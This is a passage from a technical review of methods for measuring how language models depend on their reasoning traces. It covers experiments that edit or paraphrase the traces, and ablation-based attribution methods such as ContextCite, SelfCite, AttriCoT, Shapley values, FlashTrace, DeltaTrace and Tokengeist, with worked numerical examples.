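
Putting all of BIG-Bench Hard on one level still gave difficulty a share of 97.1%. But numerical edits to multistep arithmetic make up only 3% of the data, and on two other tasks numerical edits misled the model slightly less often than text edits did. Averaging over such opposite effects makes the type of edit look unimportant, though it can matter a great deal on a given task, especially when the edit changes a number used to calculate the answer.

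MMLU alone provides better evidence that difficulty matters, because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Gemma followed 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. But at 36% accuracy with four options, many of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which any edit might have changed. All seven kinds of edit introduced errors, so the experiment cannot show how often a harmless edit would have changed the answer. The model did take up some of the errors in its continuations, since words found only in the edited step reappeared about twice as often when it followed the error as when it ignored it.

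### Reasoning models and the effect of paraphrasing

Models trained to reason at length usually recover from edits. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (February 2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata tested nine such models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine could solve. They made seven kinds of edit, including a false mathematical fact and a paragraph of Wikipedia, at five points in each trace, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. They counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct.

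Most models were robust to nearly every edit. On the logic problems, two of the 32-billion-parameter models were still about 99% accurate after five wrong steps in a row, while the accuracy of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% after one wrong step to 46% after five. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. A strong model continuing the smallest model's edited traces was robust on 97% of problems, while the smallest model continuing the strong model's edited traces was robust on 67%.

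The edits often changed the reasoning even when the answer stayed the same, so recording only the final answers would have missed these changes. The share of sentences expressing doubt about what came before was normally about 15%, but it rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the traces of QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, by 167%, and a wrong step lengthened them by 16%.

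Paraphrasing was the most consistently harmful edit, although it was supposed to preserve the meaning. In checks on 100 traces from each subject, another language model judged 92 to 98% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals. But the rewriting cut expressions of doubt to about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. Three of the nine models then wrote traces about 60% shorter. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the models lost accuracy because they stopped checking their work.

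*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) found an even clearer contrast in four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, tested on translated MMLU questions in eight languages. Paraphrases changed the answer in 16% of cases, while inserted mistakes changed it in 8%. Resck and colleagues treat their paraphrases as a form of corruption because they altered much of the text, so the difference does not necessarily show that wording matters more than truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median similarity to the original was between 0.68 and 0.82 for paraphrases, depending on the language, and at least 0.99 for inserted mistakes.

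The two edits also differed in how much of the trace they kept. The mistake edit replaced one word with its opposite and kept the rest, including any statement of the answer near the end. The paraphrase edit reworded the first three-quarters, and the model then wrote a new ending. This gave the model more opportunity to change its answer, so the twofold difference can't be attributed to rewording alone.

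Resck and colleagues also found that the models depended on their traces more often in languages with less training data. On questions that mainly test knowledge, a one-word mistake in the trace lowered the probability of the original answer by at least about 1% for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. The Yoruba figure is less certain because the models produced a usable trace and answer for only 35% of Yoruba questions. On questions that mainly test reasoning, the average effect hardly varied with the amount of training data. Resck and colleagues propose that models use the written reasoning when they cannot recall the answer, which would also help explain why Gemma followed more errors on subjects it knew less well.

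### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose a researcher changes 0110 to 1110 in step 3 of the 66666 example, and the model still answers 19. The model may never have used step 3. It may have written a correction, or used the right value, 0110, without writing it down. It may also have switched methods and converted the number to decimal. A test that records only the final answer gives step 3 the same score in all these cases.

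If the model explicitly corrects an edited sentence, it has processed that sentence. It may have made the correction because the original step was important to the answer. If the researcher counts every unchanged answer as evidence that a step was unused, the steps the model checks most carefully can appear to be the least important.

Even when the model ignores the error, the original step may have contributed to the original answer. In the apples example, the model might have taken the correct number from the intact trace, and it can still find that number in the question after the edit removes it from the trace. Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue from the edited step, instead of asking for an answer in a separate turn, prevents it from working the problem out again. But the question is still in the prompt, and some of their examples of correction refer back to it. Their 94.5%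 rate of ignoring errors on GSM8K therefore shows that Gemma could usually do without the correct step, but not that it made no use of the step when it was there.

Some experiments try to separate these possibilities. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) distinguishes recoveries whose text justifies the corrected answer from those whose text does not. The two kinds responded differently to changes in the experiment, which suggests that different mechanisms produce them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a variant in which the model sees only the corrupted trace and not the question. If the model still answers correctly, it must have worked from the trace, because it could not have solved the problem from the question.

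A changed answer is easier to interpret if following the edit would lead to a particular new answer. After the change to 1110, an answer of 20 would suggest that the model followed the edit, while 17 might only mean that the strange sentence disrupted its reasoning. Multiple-choice questions can hide this difference. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, an inserted mistake led the model to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%. The final answer alone would not have shown that the model had followed the mistake.

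## Scoring necessity and sufficiency by removing text

Ablation scores measure how removing a piece of text changes the probability of a given answer. The researcher removes the text, keeps the answer fixed and computes its new probability with a forward pass. These scores can detect effects that a test recording only the model's answer would miss. For example, deleting a step might lower an answer's probability from 0.99 to 0.60, but the model would usually still give that answer. ContextCite and SelfCite use ablation scores to trace a model's statements to documents in its prompt. Both need changes before they can attribute an answer to steps in a chain of thought.

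### ContextCite

*CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looked for the sentences in a supplied text that led a model to write a particular statement. These can differ from the sentences that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the text supports the statement, but the misread sentence still caused it.

Removing one sentence at a time would take a forward pass for every sentence. ContextCite removes random sets of sentences instead:

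1. Keep or drop each of the d sentences with equal probability. Record the choice as v_1, …, v_d, where v_i is 1 if sentence i stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Run a forward pass on the remaining text to get f(v), the probability of the original statement.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times, and fit a linear model to the results:

log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + w_1 v_1 + … + w_d v_d

4. Read each weight w_i as the score of sentence i.

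The quantity on the left is the logit of the probability. It has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model, and it is close to the log probability when the probability is small. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For one question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough to score 98 sentences. Two of the sentences mattered, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

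Effects do not add up this way when text is redundant. If either of two sentences is enough to produce the statement, removing one changes nothing, so removing sentences one at a time gives both a score of zero. Random ablations drop both sentences a quarter of the time, so without the penalty, the linear model would give each sentence half the effect of removing both. This makes random ablation useful for reasoning traces, which are often repetitive.

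### SelfCite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablation to judge citations that the model itself proposes. The model reads a document with numbered sentences, answers a question about it, and cites sentence numbers after each statement. Let r be a statement, C the whole document and E the cited sentences. Two scores measure the quality of the citation:

necessity (probability drop) = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

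sufficiency (probability hold) = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

The question and the earlier part of the response stay in the prompt throughout. The reward is the sum of the two scores. Since log p(r | C) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, it cancels:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

For example, suppose the three log probabilities are as follows.

| Text in the prompt | Log probability of the statement | Probability |
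|---|---|---|
| Whole document | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Document without the cited sentences | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| Cited sentences alone | −0.5 | 0.61 |

The drop is −0.2 − (−3.2) = 3.0, and the hold is −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3. The reward is their sum, 2.7, so the statement is about 15 times as probable with only the cited sentences as with those sentences removed.

The cancellation saves a forward pass but discards information. If the log probability with the whole document had been −3.0, the reward would still be 2.7, but the drop would be 0.2 and the hold 2.5. Removing the citation would then hardly matter, because other text in the document already made the statement improbable. Reporting the two scores separately is better for attribution.

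Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. In best-of-N selection, the model samples ten citations for each statement, about five of them distinct on average, and the program keeps the one with the highest reward and leaves the statement unchanged. In preference training, the model learns to favour the selected citation over the one it first wrote, so that it can produce better citations without the search. They trained on 2,000 questions with the SimPO algorithm.

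The selected citations tended to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could simply learn to cite more text. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the rejected citation until both covered the same number of sentences. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several passages, training with this length balancing raised the citation score from 64.1 to 71.5. Without it, the score fell to 60.5, and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens.

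The score is an F1 score that combines GPT-4o's judgments of how fully the cited sentences support the statement and how many of them are relevant. The table gives averages over the five datasets of LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for citing long documents.

| Starting model | Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
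| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on ContextCite's citations | No further method | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on ContextCite's citations | SelfCite, training and selection | 71.5 |
| LongCite-8B | No further method | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B | SelfCite, selection only | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B | SelfCite, training only | 77.9 |
| LongCite-8B | SelfCite, training and selection | 79.1 |

SelfCite's best result is 10.2 points above ContextCite's, but nearly half of this gap comes from its starting model, LongCite-8B. That model had already learned to cite from a large annotated dataset, and it scored 4.9 points above ContextCite without SelfCite. When both methods start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without those annotations, the gap is 2.6 points. Chuang and colleagues say SelfCite does better because it only has to rank a few plausible citations, while ContextCite estimates the importance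 of every sentence from scratch.

The benchmark also measures whether the cited text supports the statement, not whether that text caused the model to write it. A higher score therefore shows that SelfCite is better at citation, but not that it is better at causal attribution.

### Applying the reward to a trace

SelfCite attributes statements to documents. To apply its reward to reasoning, let the steps of the trace take the place of the document and the answer take the place of the statement. For a question q, a trace S, an answer a and a chosen set of steps E, the score is

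score(E) = log p(a | q, E) − log p(a | q, S without E)

Scoring every step separately takes two forward passes per step, which is still far cheaper than sampling rollouts.

However, the model writes each step of a trace after reading the earlier ones, whereas the sentences of a document exist before the model reads any of them. Deleting step 2 of the 66666 trace leaves steps 3 to 5, which the model wrote with step 2 in view. The score therefore measures how much the model uses the text of step 2 when it answers, and leaves out any influence step 2 had on the later steps.

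The question also stays in the prompt. If the model can answer from the question alone, both probabilities in the formula will be close to 1 and every step will score about zero.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, apply ablation to traces under the name thought attribution. They take each sentence of the model's final response as the output and score the sentences or tokens of the trace that precedes it. Their method, AT2, reduces the cost by predicting the effects of ablations from the model's attention. As a model processes a token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which control how much information each head takes from them. The average weight over all heads is an unreliable guide to influence, so AT2 learns how much to trust each head:

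score of source i = Σ θ_h A_h(i), where the sum runs over all heads h

Here A_h(i) is the attention that head h gives to source i while the model writes the response sentence, and θ_h is the head's learned coefficient. Learning the coefficients took 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new response takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

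AT2 was tested for thought attribution on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, using questions about paragraphs of text and survey questions about global issues. One measure was how much the log probability of the response sentence fell when the five highest-scoring sources were removed. The other was how well the scores ranked random ablations by their effect. AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient-based method on both measures. It did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to each response, as ContextCite does, which requires at least 32 forward passes per response.

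Both measures are based on removing text, so these results show that AT2 predicts the effects of ablation well, but not that ablation finds the reasoning that led to the response. In one example, the model had to say how important it was that religious minorities could practise their religion freely. AT2 and the linear model with 256 ablations both highlighted the last sentence of the trace, which the response repeated almost word for word. The model probably copied from that sentence, but this doesn't explain how it reached the view in it.

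### Why the last line gets the credit

The last line of a trace often states the answer. Removing it can make the answer much less probable, and keeping only that line is usually enough to preserve the answer. It therefore scores well on both necessity and sufficiency. The 66666 trace shows what this does to the other steps. (These probabilities are invented.)

| | Step 3 (the leading zero) | Step 5 ("20 minus 1 is 19") |
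|---|---|---|
| Probability of 19 with the whole trace | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Probability without this step | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Probability with only this step | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Necessity | 0.01 | 1.17 |
| Sufficiency | −0.89 | −0.02 |
| Combined score | −0.88 | 1.15 |

Step 3 gave the reason for subtracting 1, yet its score is negative. Better wording could not have raised that score much. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so a step's combined score cannot exceed −log p(a | q, S without E). With step 5 still in the trace, that limit is −log 0.96, or about 0.04.

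Random ablations reduce the problem because they remove the last line half of the time. Suppose the model answers 19 whenever either step 5 or all of steps 2, 3 and 4 remain, and otherwise answers 20. Without a penalty, the linear model would give step 5 seven-eighths of the full effect and each of the other three steps one-eighth. An earlier step only matters when step 5 is missing and the other two steps are present, which happens in one of eight ablations. The earlier steps would get even less credit in a longer derivation. If the model needed ten of them to work out the answer, each would get about a thousandth of the full effect.

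In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) measured how much of a trace's value lies in its last line. Their models wrote a trace about a set of passages, then answered with both the trace and the passages in the prompt. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the last line gave an accuracy within 2.0 percentage points of the full trace on both question sets. Removing only the last line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points, while removing the entire trace lowered it by 6.5 to 11.6, so the other lines must have kept some value without the last one. Because the passages were still in the prompt, the models could also look there for facts removed from the trace. Earlier lines may matter more in mathematics, where the intermediate results appear only in the trace.

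Li and colleagues also found that models often copy an answer from the trace. They replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant passage. Across four Qwen3 models, 40 to 64% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The models gave the inserted title as their answer in 28 to 42% of the edited cases, although the correct evidence was still in the prompt.

The last line may deserve its high score if the aim is to find the text from which the model took its answer, but that line still depends on the text before it. On the harder question set, Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of questions correctly when its passages included irrelevant ones. Removing the irrelevant passages after the model had written its trace raised accuracy to 39.5%, and removing them beforehand raised it to 47.0%. Much of the passages' effect thus came through the trace. An ablation at answer time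 misses this indirect influence, whether it comes from a passage or an earlier step.

Necessity also doesn't predict whether a model will follow a wrong trace. Li and colleagues tested this by changing the passages to contradict the trace. When gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, continued directly from its trace, it followed the passages in 24.0% of HotpotQA conflicts. When it received the same trace in a new message with reasoning turned off, it followed the passages in 78.0%. Yet in cases without a conflict, removing the trace lowered accuracy by the same 4.7 points in both arrangements.

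### Hiding the answer or changing the target

One remedy is to hide the stated answer before scoring the other steps. Replacing "19" with a blank is not enough, because "20 minus 1 is" still reveals the answer. The researcher may have to delete the whole step, as Nikankin and colleagues did, and keep only the traces that still lead to the answer. Those traces may be unusual, for instance because they contain more repetition or come from easier problems.

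A second remedy is to measure the probability of step 5 given steps 1 to 4, instead of the probability of the final answer. Step 3 can now get credit for making "20 minus 1" more probable. Repeating this for each earlier step produces scores between pairs of steps. But copying can still distort these scores. If the model had written "that gives 19" twice, the first occurrence would get most of the credit for the second.

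Comparing forced answers before and after a step also prevents the model from copying from later text, but it has the usual drawbacks of cutting a trace short.

### Regenerating the later steps

A different approach replaces a step and has a model rewrite everything after it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, base their version on the probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, a concept from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Let y be the correct answer, A_S the answer from the original trace S, and A_S′ the answer after the replacement and rewriting. The PNS of the step is the probability that the original trace gives the correct answer and the altered one does not:

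PNS = P(A_S = y and A_S′ ≠ y)

This usually requires an assumption about how the two outcomes are related, because an experiment observes only one of them at a time. Yu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the original trace always gives the correct answer. Whenever the altered trace fails, the original would then have succeeded, so the formula becomes

PNS = 1 − P(A_S′ = y)

The program first checks that the original trace leads to the correct answer. For each step in order, it then substitutes a step with a different meaning and samples k continuations. A second model checks each continuation for correctness and coherence. The estimated probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 1 minus the average result of these checks, and the program deletes the step if the estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

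This approach can reverse the ranking of the steps in the 66666 trace. If the model replaced step 3 with something else and 50 of 100 continuations still reached 19, step 3 would have a PNS of 0.50. Replacing step 5 would probably matter much less, since the model could work out 19 again from steps 1 to 4. If 95 of 100 continuations did so, step 5 would have a PNS of 0.05, although it had the highest ablation score. The ablation score reflects where the model read the answer, while PNS reflects how hard it would be to reach the answer by another route.

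Yu and colleagues used PNS to shorten traces. These are their results for Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct when the model simply continued from the preceding steps. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Problem set | Average steps, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8.1, 2.0 | 90.0%, 97.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.7, 3.0 | 69.7%, 74.5% |
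| MATH-500 | 9.2, 5.1 | 82.6%, 87.4% |
| AIME | 12.5, 12.3 | 16.7%, 23.3% |

The program used the correct answers to decide what to delete, so the higher accuracy does not show that shorter reasoning works better on new problems. In a fairer test, three small reasoning models were trained on 1,229 traces, either pruned or unpruned, and tested on four benchmarks. The models trained on pruned traces were more accurate in 11 of the 12 comparisons and wrote fewer steps in all 12. The deleted steps were evidently not needed to teach these models to answer well, but the model that wrote the steps may still have used them.

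The estimate's baseline is also flawed because it is a complete trace already known to succeed, while the newly sampled continuations could fail for reasons unrelated to the replaced step. If only 30 of 100 continuations succeed on a hard problem even with the original step intact, a step with no effect would have a PNS of 0.70. This may help explain why the program deleted three-quarters of the steps on GSM8K and almost none on AIME, though harder problems may also need more of their steps. Sampling continuations from the end of the original step as well would provide a fair baseline.

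Yu and colleagues define PNS only for traces that reach the correct answer. Using it to look for the source of a mistake would require setting y to the answer the model originally gave.

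## Tracing influence from step to step

An early reasoning step can influence an answer entirely through later steps. The low ablation score of step 3 in the 66666 trace reflects only its direct effect on the answer, with the later text held fixed. Its total effect also includes how the later text would change without it, such as losing the subtraction in step 5. Scores for the answer alone cannot show which later steps carried this influence, so some methods measure how each step affects every later one.

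### A matrix of pairwise scores

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into units x_1, …, x_S and the output into units y_1, …, y_T. The output units include the final answer.
2. Delete one unit and run a forward pass on the remaining text. For each later output unit y_t, record L_t, the mean log probability of its tokens.
3. Repeat this for every unit.
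4. For each output unit, fit a linear equation to the recorded values:

L_t = γ_t + Σ α_(s,t) I(x_s) + Σ β_(τ,t) I(y_τ) + error

The first sum runs over all prompt units and the second over the output units before y_t. I(·) is 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient β_(τ,t) is the score for the influence of output unit τ on output unit t, and α_(s,t) is the corresponding score for prompt unit s. Wei and colleagues call the set of equations a structural causal model because each equation shows what one unit depends on.

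The equation has the same form as ContextCite's linear model, but it is fitted separately for every step instead of once for a single statement. When each run deletes only one unit and the fit does not penalize large coefficients, the fit is exact, and each coefficient is the fall in L_t when the earlier unit is deleted.

Each forward pass covers all the later units, so the method needs only S + T passes. In a trace of 144 sentences, 144 passes are enough to score all 10,296 pairs of sentences. For the short 66666 trace, the scores might look like this. (These numbers are invented.)

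| Deleted unit | Effect on step 2 | Effect on step 3 | Effect on step 4 | Effect on step 5 | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Step 2 | | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Step 3 | | | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Step 4 | | | | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Step 5 | | | | | 1.2 |

Only step 5 has a direct effect on the answer. Step 5 depends on step 2, which supplies the 20, and step 2 depends on step 1, which supplies the five digits. This chain leaves out steps 3 and 4, even though they give the reason for subtracting 1.

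Wei and colleagues also used the matrices to compare the influence of the prompt with that of the earlier output. The prompt's relative influence was high for the first steps, then fell, and generally peaked again between 50% and 80% of the way through. They suggest that models return to the question to check an answer they have reached, but have not yet tested this.

### Perturbation curves

Wei and colleagues judge such scores with a perturbation curve. For each output unit, they delete the highest-ranked earlier unit, then the top two, and so on, up to 20% of the earlier units. Each time, they record how far the output unit's log probability falls. A good ranking produces a large fall early on, which increases the area under the curve.

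For example, suppose 15 units come before a step, so the test deletes up to three of them. Deleting unit A lowers the step's log probability by 2.0, deleting B lowers it by 0.6, and deleting C lowers it by 0.4, and these effects are additive.

| Units deleted | Fall with the ranking A, B, C | Fall with the ranking C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
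| Area under the curve | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Both rankings find the same three units, but the one that starts with the most important unit has the larger area.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The closest competitor was the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which needs about as many forward passes as AttriCoT. The table compares AttriCoT with the better of two versions of that method. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles.

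| Dataset | AttriCoT's gain in area, range over four models |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3% to 19% |
| MATH-500 | 10% to 17% |
| MMLU-Pro | 9% to 16% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12% to 21% |
| ZebraLogic | −0.2% to 4% |

AttriCoT had the larger area in 19 of the 20 comparisons. Rankings produced by asking language models which units mattered had smaller areas than those from either method.

However, this test favours AttriCoT because it largely repeats the measurement that produced the scores. The test and the scoring both delete text and record the fall in the log probability of the same fixed unit. At the first point on the curve, no method can beat unpenalized single-deletion scores, because they rank the unit whose deletion causes the largest fall first. A method that detected a model's use of a step another way would do badly whenever deletion failed to reveal that use. As with AT2, the results show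 only that the scores predict the effects of deletion well.

Research on image models gives further reason for caution. *AttributionLab* (2023) used an artificial setting in which the important features were known in advance. Perturbation tests agreed much less with this ground truth when the altered images were unlike the training data. A trace with missing sentences may also be unlike the model's training data. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed depending on what replaced the deleted parts of the image.

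### Blocking attention

Bogdan and colleagues built a similar matrix by blocking attention. They prevent all later tokens from attending to a chosen sentence, in every layer and attention head, and run a forward pass. At each later position, they compare the next-token probabilities p and q, with and without the block, using the KL divergence:

KL = Σ p(w) log(p(w) / q(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w

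The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A later sentence's score is the logarithm of the divergence, averaged over the sentence's tokens.

This measure can detect changes that AttriCoT does not. Suppose the token in the trace has a probability of 0.5 with and without the block, but two alternatives swap probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.04, while the log probability of the token in the trace is unchanged. The divergence also doesn't show whether the block made that token more or less likely.

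Blocking attention keeps the later text fixed, so it measures direct effects. Bogdan and colleagues compared the results with a measure of total effects based on resampling. It measures how much more often a similar later sentence appears when the model has written the chosen sentence than when it has written something different. The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. The average was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have fewer sentences between them to carry indirect effects.

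Bogdan and colleagues consider these correlations substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Still, a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ranks, so the methods must often identify different links as strong. Bogdan and colleagues also acknowledge that blocking attention makes the model process information unlike any in its training.

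In the real 66666 trace, the method linked sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck its first answer of 20, to two much later sentences. Sentence 43 deals with the conflict between 20 and 19, and sentence 66 explains the conflict with the remark about leading zeros. The method also linked sentence 32, which states the decimal value, to sentence 59, which confirms it. The model had derived 19 before these later sentences, so scores for the final answer alone would probably not show these links.

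### When either of two steps is enough

In the invented matrix above, steps 3 and 4 both score zero for step 5 because either one alone is enough to suggest the correction for the leading zero. Suppose deleting both would lower the mean log probability of step 5 by 0.8.

A variant of AttriCoT also deletes random pairs of units, which doubles the number of forward passes. If the sample included steps 3 and 4 together, the linear fit would give both some credit. But a text with 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the variant tries only about 100 of them. The variant increased the area under the perturbation curve by about 1% at most. Wei and colleagues list the reliance on single deletions as a limit of their method, along with the linear equations, which cannot represent the fact that step 3 matters only when step 4 is missing.

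The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, handles redundancy by considering every combination of steps. Imagine adding the steps to the text one at a time in a random order, with each going into its original position. A step's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the score when it joins, taken over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

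Here n is the number of steps, v(S) is the score when only the steps in set S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain step i. In the example, step 3 raises the score by 0.8 if it is added before step 4 and by nothing if it is added afterwards. Steps 3 and 4 each contribute 0.4 on average, so each gets half the credit.

Shapley values don't distinguish two steps that can replace each other from two steps that are both necessary, but single deletions do:

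| | Either step is enough | Both steps are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after deleting step 3 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fall after deleting step 4 only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fall after deleting both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value of each step | 0.4 | 0.4 |

It therefore makes sense to report both kinds of score.

Gao (2023), in *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, applied Shapley values to the numbers in a trace, removing numbers by replacing them with underscores. If a model uses the most common value among three copies of a number, changing one copy has little effect, but each copy gets a Shapley value of one-third. In Gao's example, credit was spread over more of the earlier numbers in more capable models, but the example is a single sentence, which is weak evidence of a trend.

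One reader objected that Shapley values assume the pieces can join in any order, while the order of text matters. The formula keeps the remaining steps in their original order, but it includes cases where a conclusion is present without the steps that led to it. A model would rarely write such a text itself.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because n steps have 2^n possible subsets, which is more than a billion for 30 steps. *SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of evaluations by sampling. For each unit and each possible set size, it draws up to m random sets of the other units and compares the score with and without the unit. This takes at most 2mn² evaluations, or 18,000 for 30 units and ten samples per size. That is practical for short texts but still far more than the 30 passes needed to delete each unit individually.

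Xin and colleagues score the mathematical expressions in worked examples in the prompt, not the steps of the model's own trace. They assume that these expressions rarely duplicate one another, which is less likely to hold in a long trace where the model repeats and checks its results. Their published formula for v gives a correct answer its average log probability, which is negative, and gives a wrong answer zero. Taken literally, the formula ranks wrong answers above correct ones, so they presumably used a different scale in practice.

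There is some evidence that the extra computation can improve rankings. *SkillShapley* (2026) scores blocks of written instructions for AI agents. Deleting blocks in order of their exact Shapley values reduced performance faster than deleting them in the order given by simpler rankings. As with AttriCoT, though, both the scores and the test rely on deletion.

### Following influence back to the question

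Indirect influence also makes it hard to find which words in the question an answer depends on. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an existing method to attribute answers to all earlier tokens. As the traces grew longer, the reasoning's share of the credit rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of relevant prompt tokens that the method ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% to below 10%.

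Their own method, FlashTrace, follows the credit back in stages. It starts by dividing the credit for the answer among the prompt and the trace. It then takes the trace tokens, weighted by the credit they received, and divides that credit among the tokens that influenced them. The total credit for the prompt is

w = w_0 + ρ_0 w_1 + ρ_0 ρ_1 w_2 + …

where w_k is the credit that stage k gives directly to the prompt tokens and ρ_k is the share that goes to the trace. Suppose the first stage gives 10% to the question and 90% to the trace, and the next gives 40% to the question. The question's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40, or 0.46.

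FlashTrace processes a whole span of text at once instead of one token at a time. It took less than 20 seconds on a 5,000-token span, compared with over 38 minutes for the fastest alternative. Its scores estimate how much of each token's internal representation passes into the later text. Pan and colleagues say this is not a direct causal effect, and they use deletion tests to check whether the scores predict one.

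*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a measured effect instead. The method runs the model on the original prompt and again with the chosen tokens masked, keeping the response (the reasoning and answer) fixed. It measures the change in the response's log probability, ΔF, then works backward through the network to divide ΔF among the masked tokens.

Ordinary gradients describe only very small changes, so they would not add up to ΔF. Suppose an operation squares its input, which is 1 with masking and 3 without it. The output rises from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, which would give a change of 6 × 2 = 12. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the two points, which is 4 and gives the correct change of 4 × 2 = 8. When both inputs to a multiplication change, DeltaTrace averages over the two orders in which they could have changed, as a Shapley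 value would. The token scores then add up to ΔF, and a negative score means that a token made the response less probable.

Liang and colleagues compared seven methods on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with the model Qwen3-8B. In one deletion test, DeltaTrace did best on 10 of the tasks. That test masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence marker that DeltaTrace uses to calculate its scores, so it has the same bias as the test of AttriCoT. Tasks in which the researchers hid the relevant facts in a long text are better evidence, because the correct sources are known. On six of these, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of the relevant tokens than FlashTrace did. But all these scores are for prompt tokens. To score the steps of a trace, researchers would have to treat the earlier steps as part of the prompt and a later step as the response.

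*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) traces influence through conversations in which an AI agent uses tools. In one example, the agent told a customer that travel insurance would provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution method pointed to the message just before this claim, which confirmed a cancellation but did not mention insurance. It missed a much earlier message in which the customer gave a health reason for cancelling.

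Tokengeist applies an attribution method repeatedly. It finds the three earlier messages with the highest scores, then looks for the sources of any that the agent wrote, and continues until it reaches messages from the user, for up to eight rounds. If a source is a tool's output, Tokengeist goes back to the message in which the agent called the tool. When Tang and colleagues tested this on 685 conversations, applying the attribution methods once found 11 to 38% of the original sources, while applying them repeatedly found 82 to 94%.

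A search that selects more messages will find more sources, but the F1 score for links between messages, which penalizes false links, also rose by 23 to 44 points with the two strongest attention-based methods. In the larger of the two datasets, a control that followed only the links from tool outputs to tool calls raised the share of sources found by at most 4 points.

The test measures agreement with a plausible account of where the information came from, because language models wrote the reference answers and people only partly checked them. The figures therefore do not show that the sources caused the agent's claims. In the larger dataset, repeated searching raised the share of sources found from 40% to 77%, even with a method that only compares the meanings of messages, without examining the model. That method was much less accurate at identifying the links, with an F1 score of 15%.

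The same approach could follow an AttriCoT matrix backward from the answer, but a chain of direct effects does not guarantee an indirect effect. In the 66666 trace, deleting step 1 ("It has five digits") might make the phrase "The leading 6" in step 3 less probable. Step 5 might depend on step 3 only for the fact that this digit starts with a zero. Combining the two links would give step 1 credit for the subtraction in step 5, although step 1 affected only the wording of step 3. Measuring the total effect of step 1 requires having the model write the rest of the trace again.

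## Resampling the trace from a chosen step

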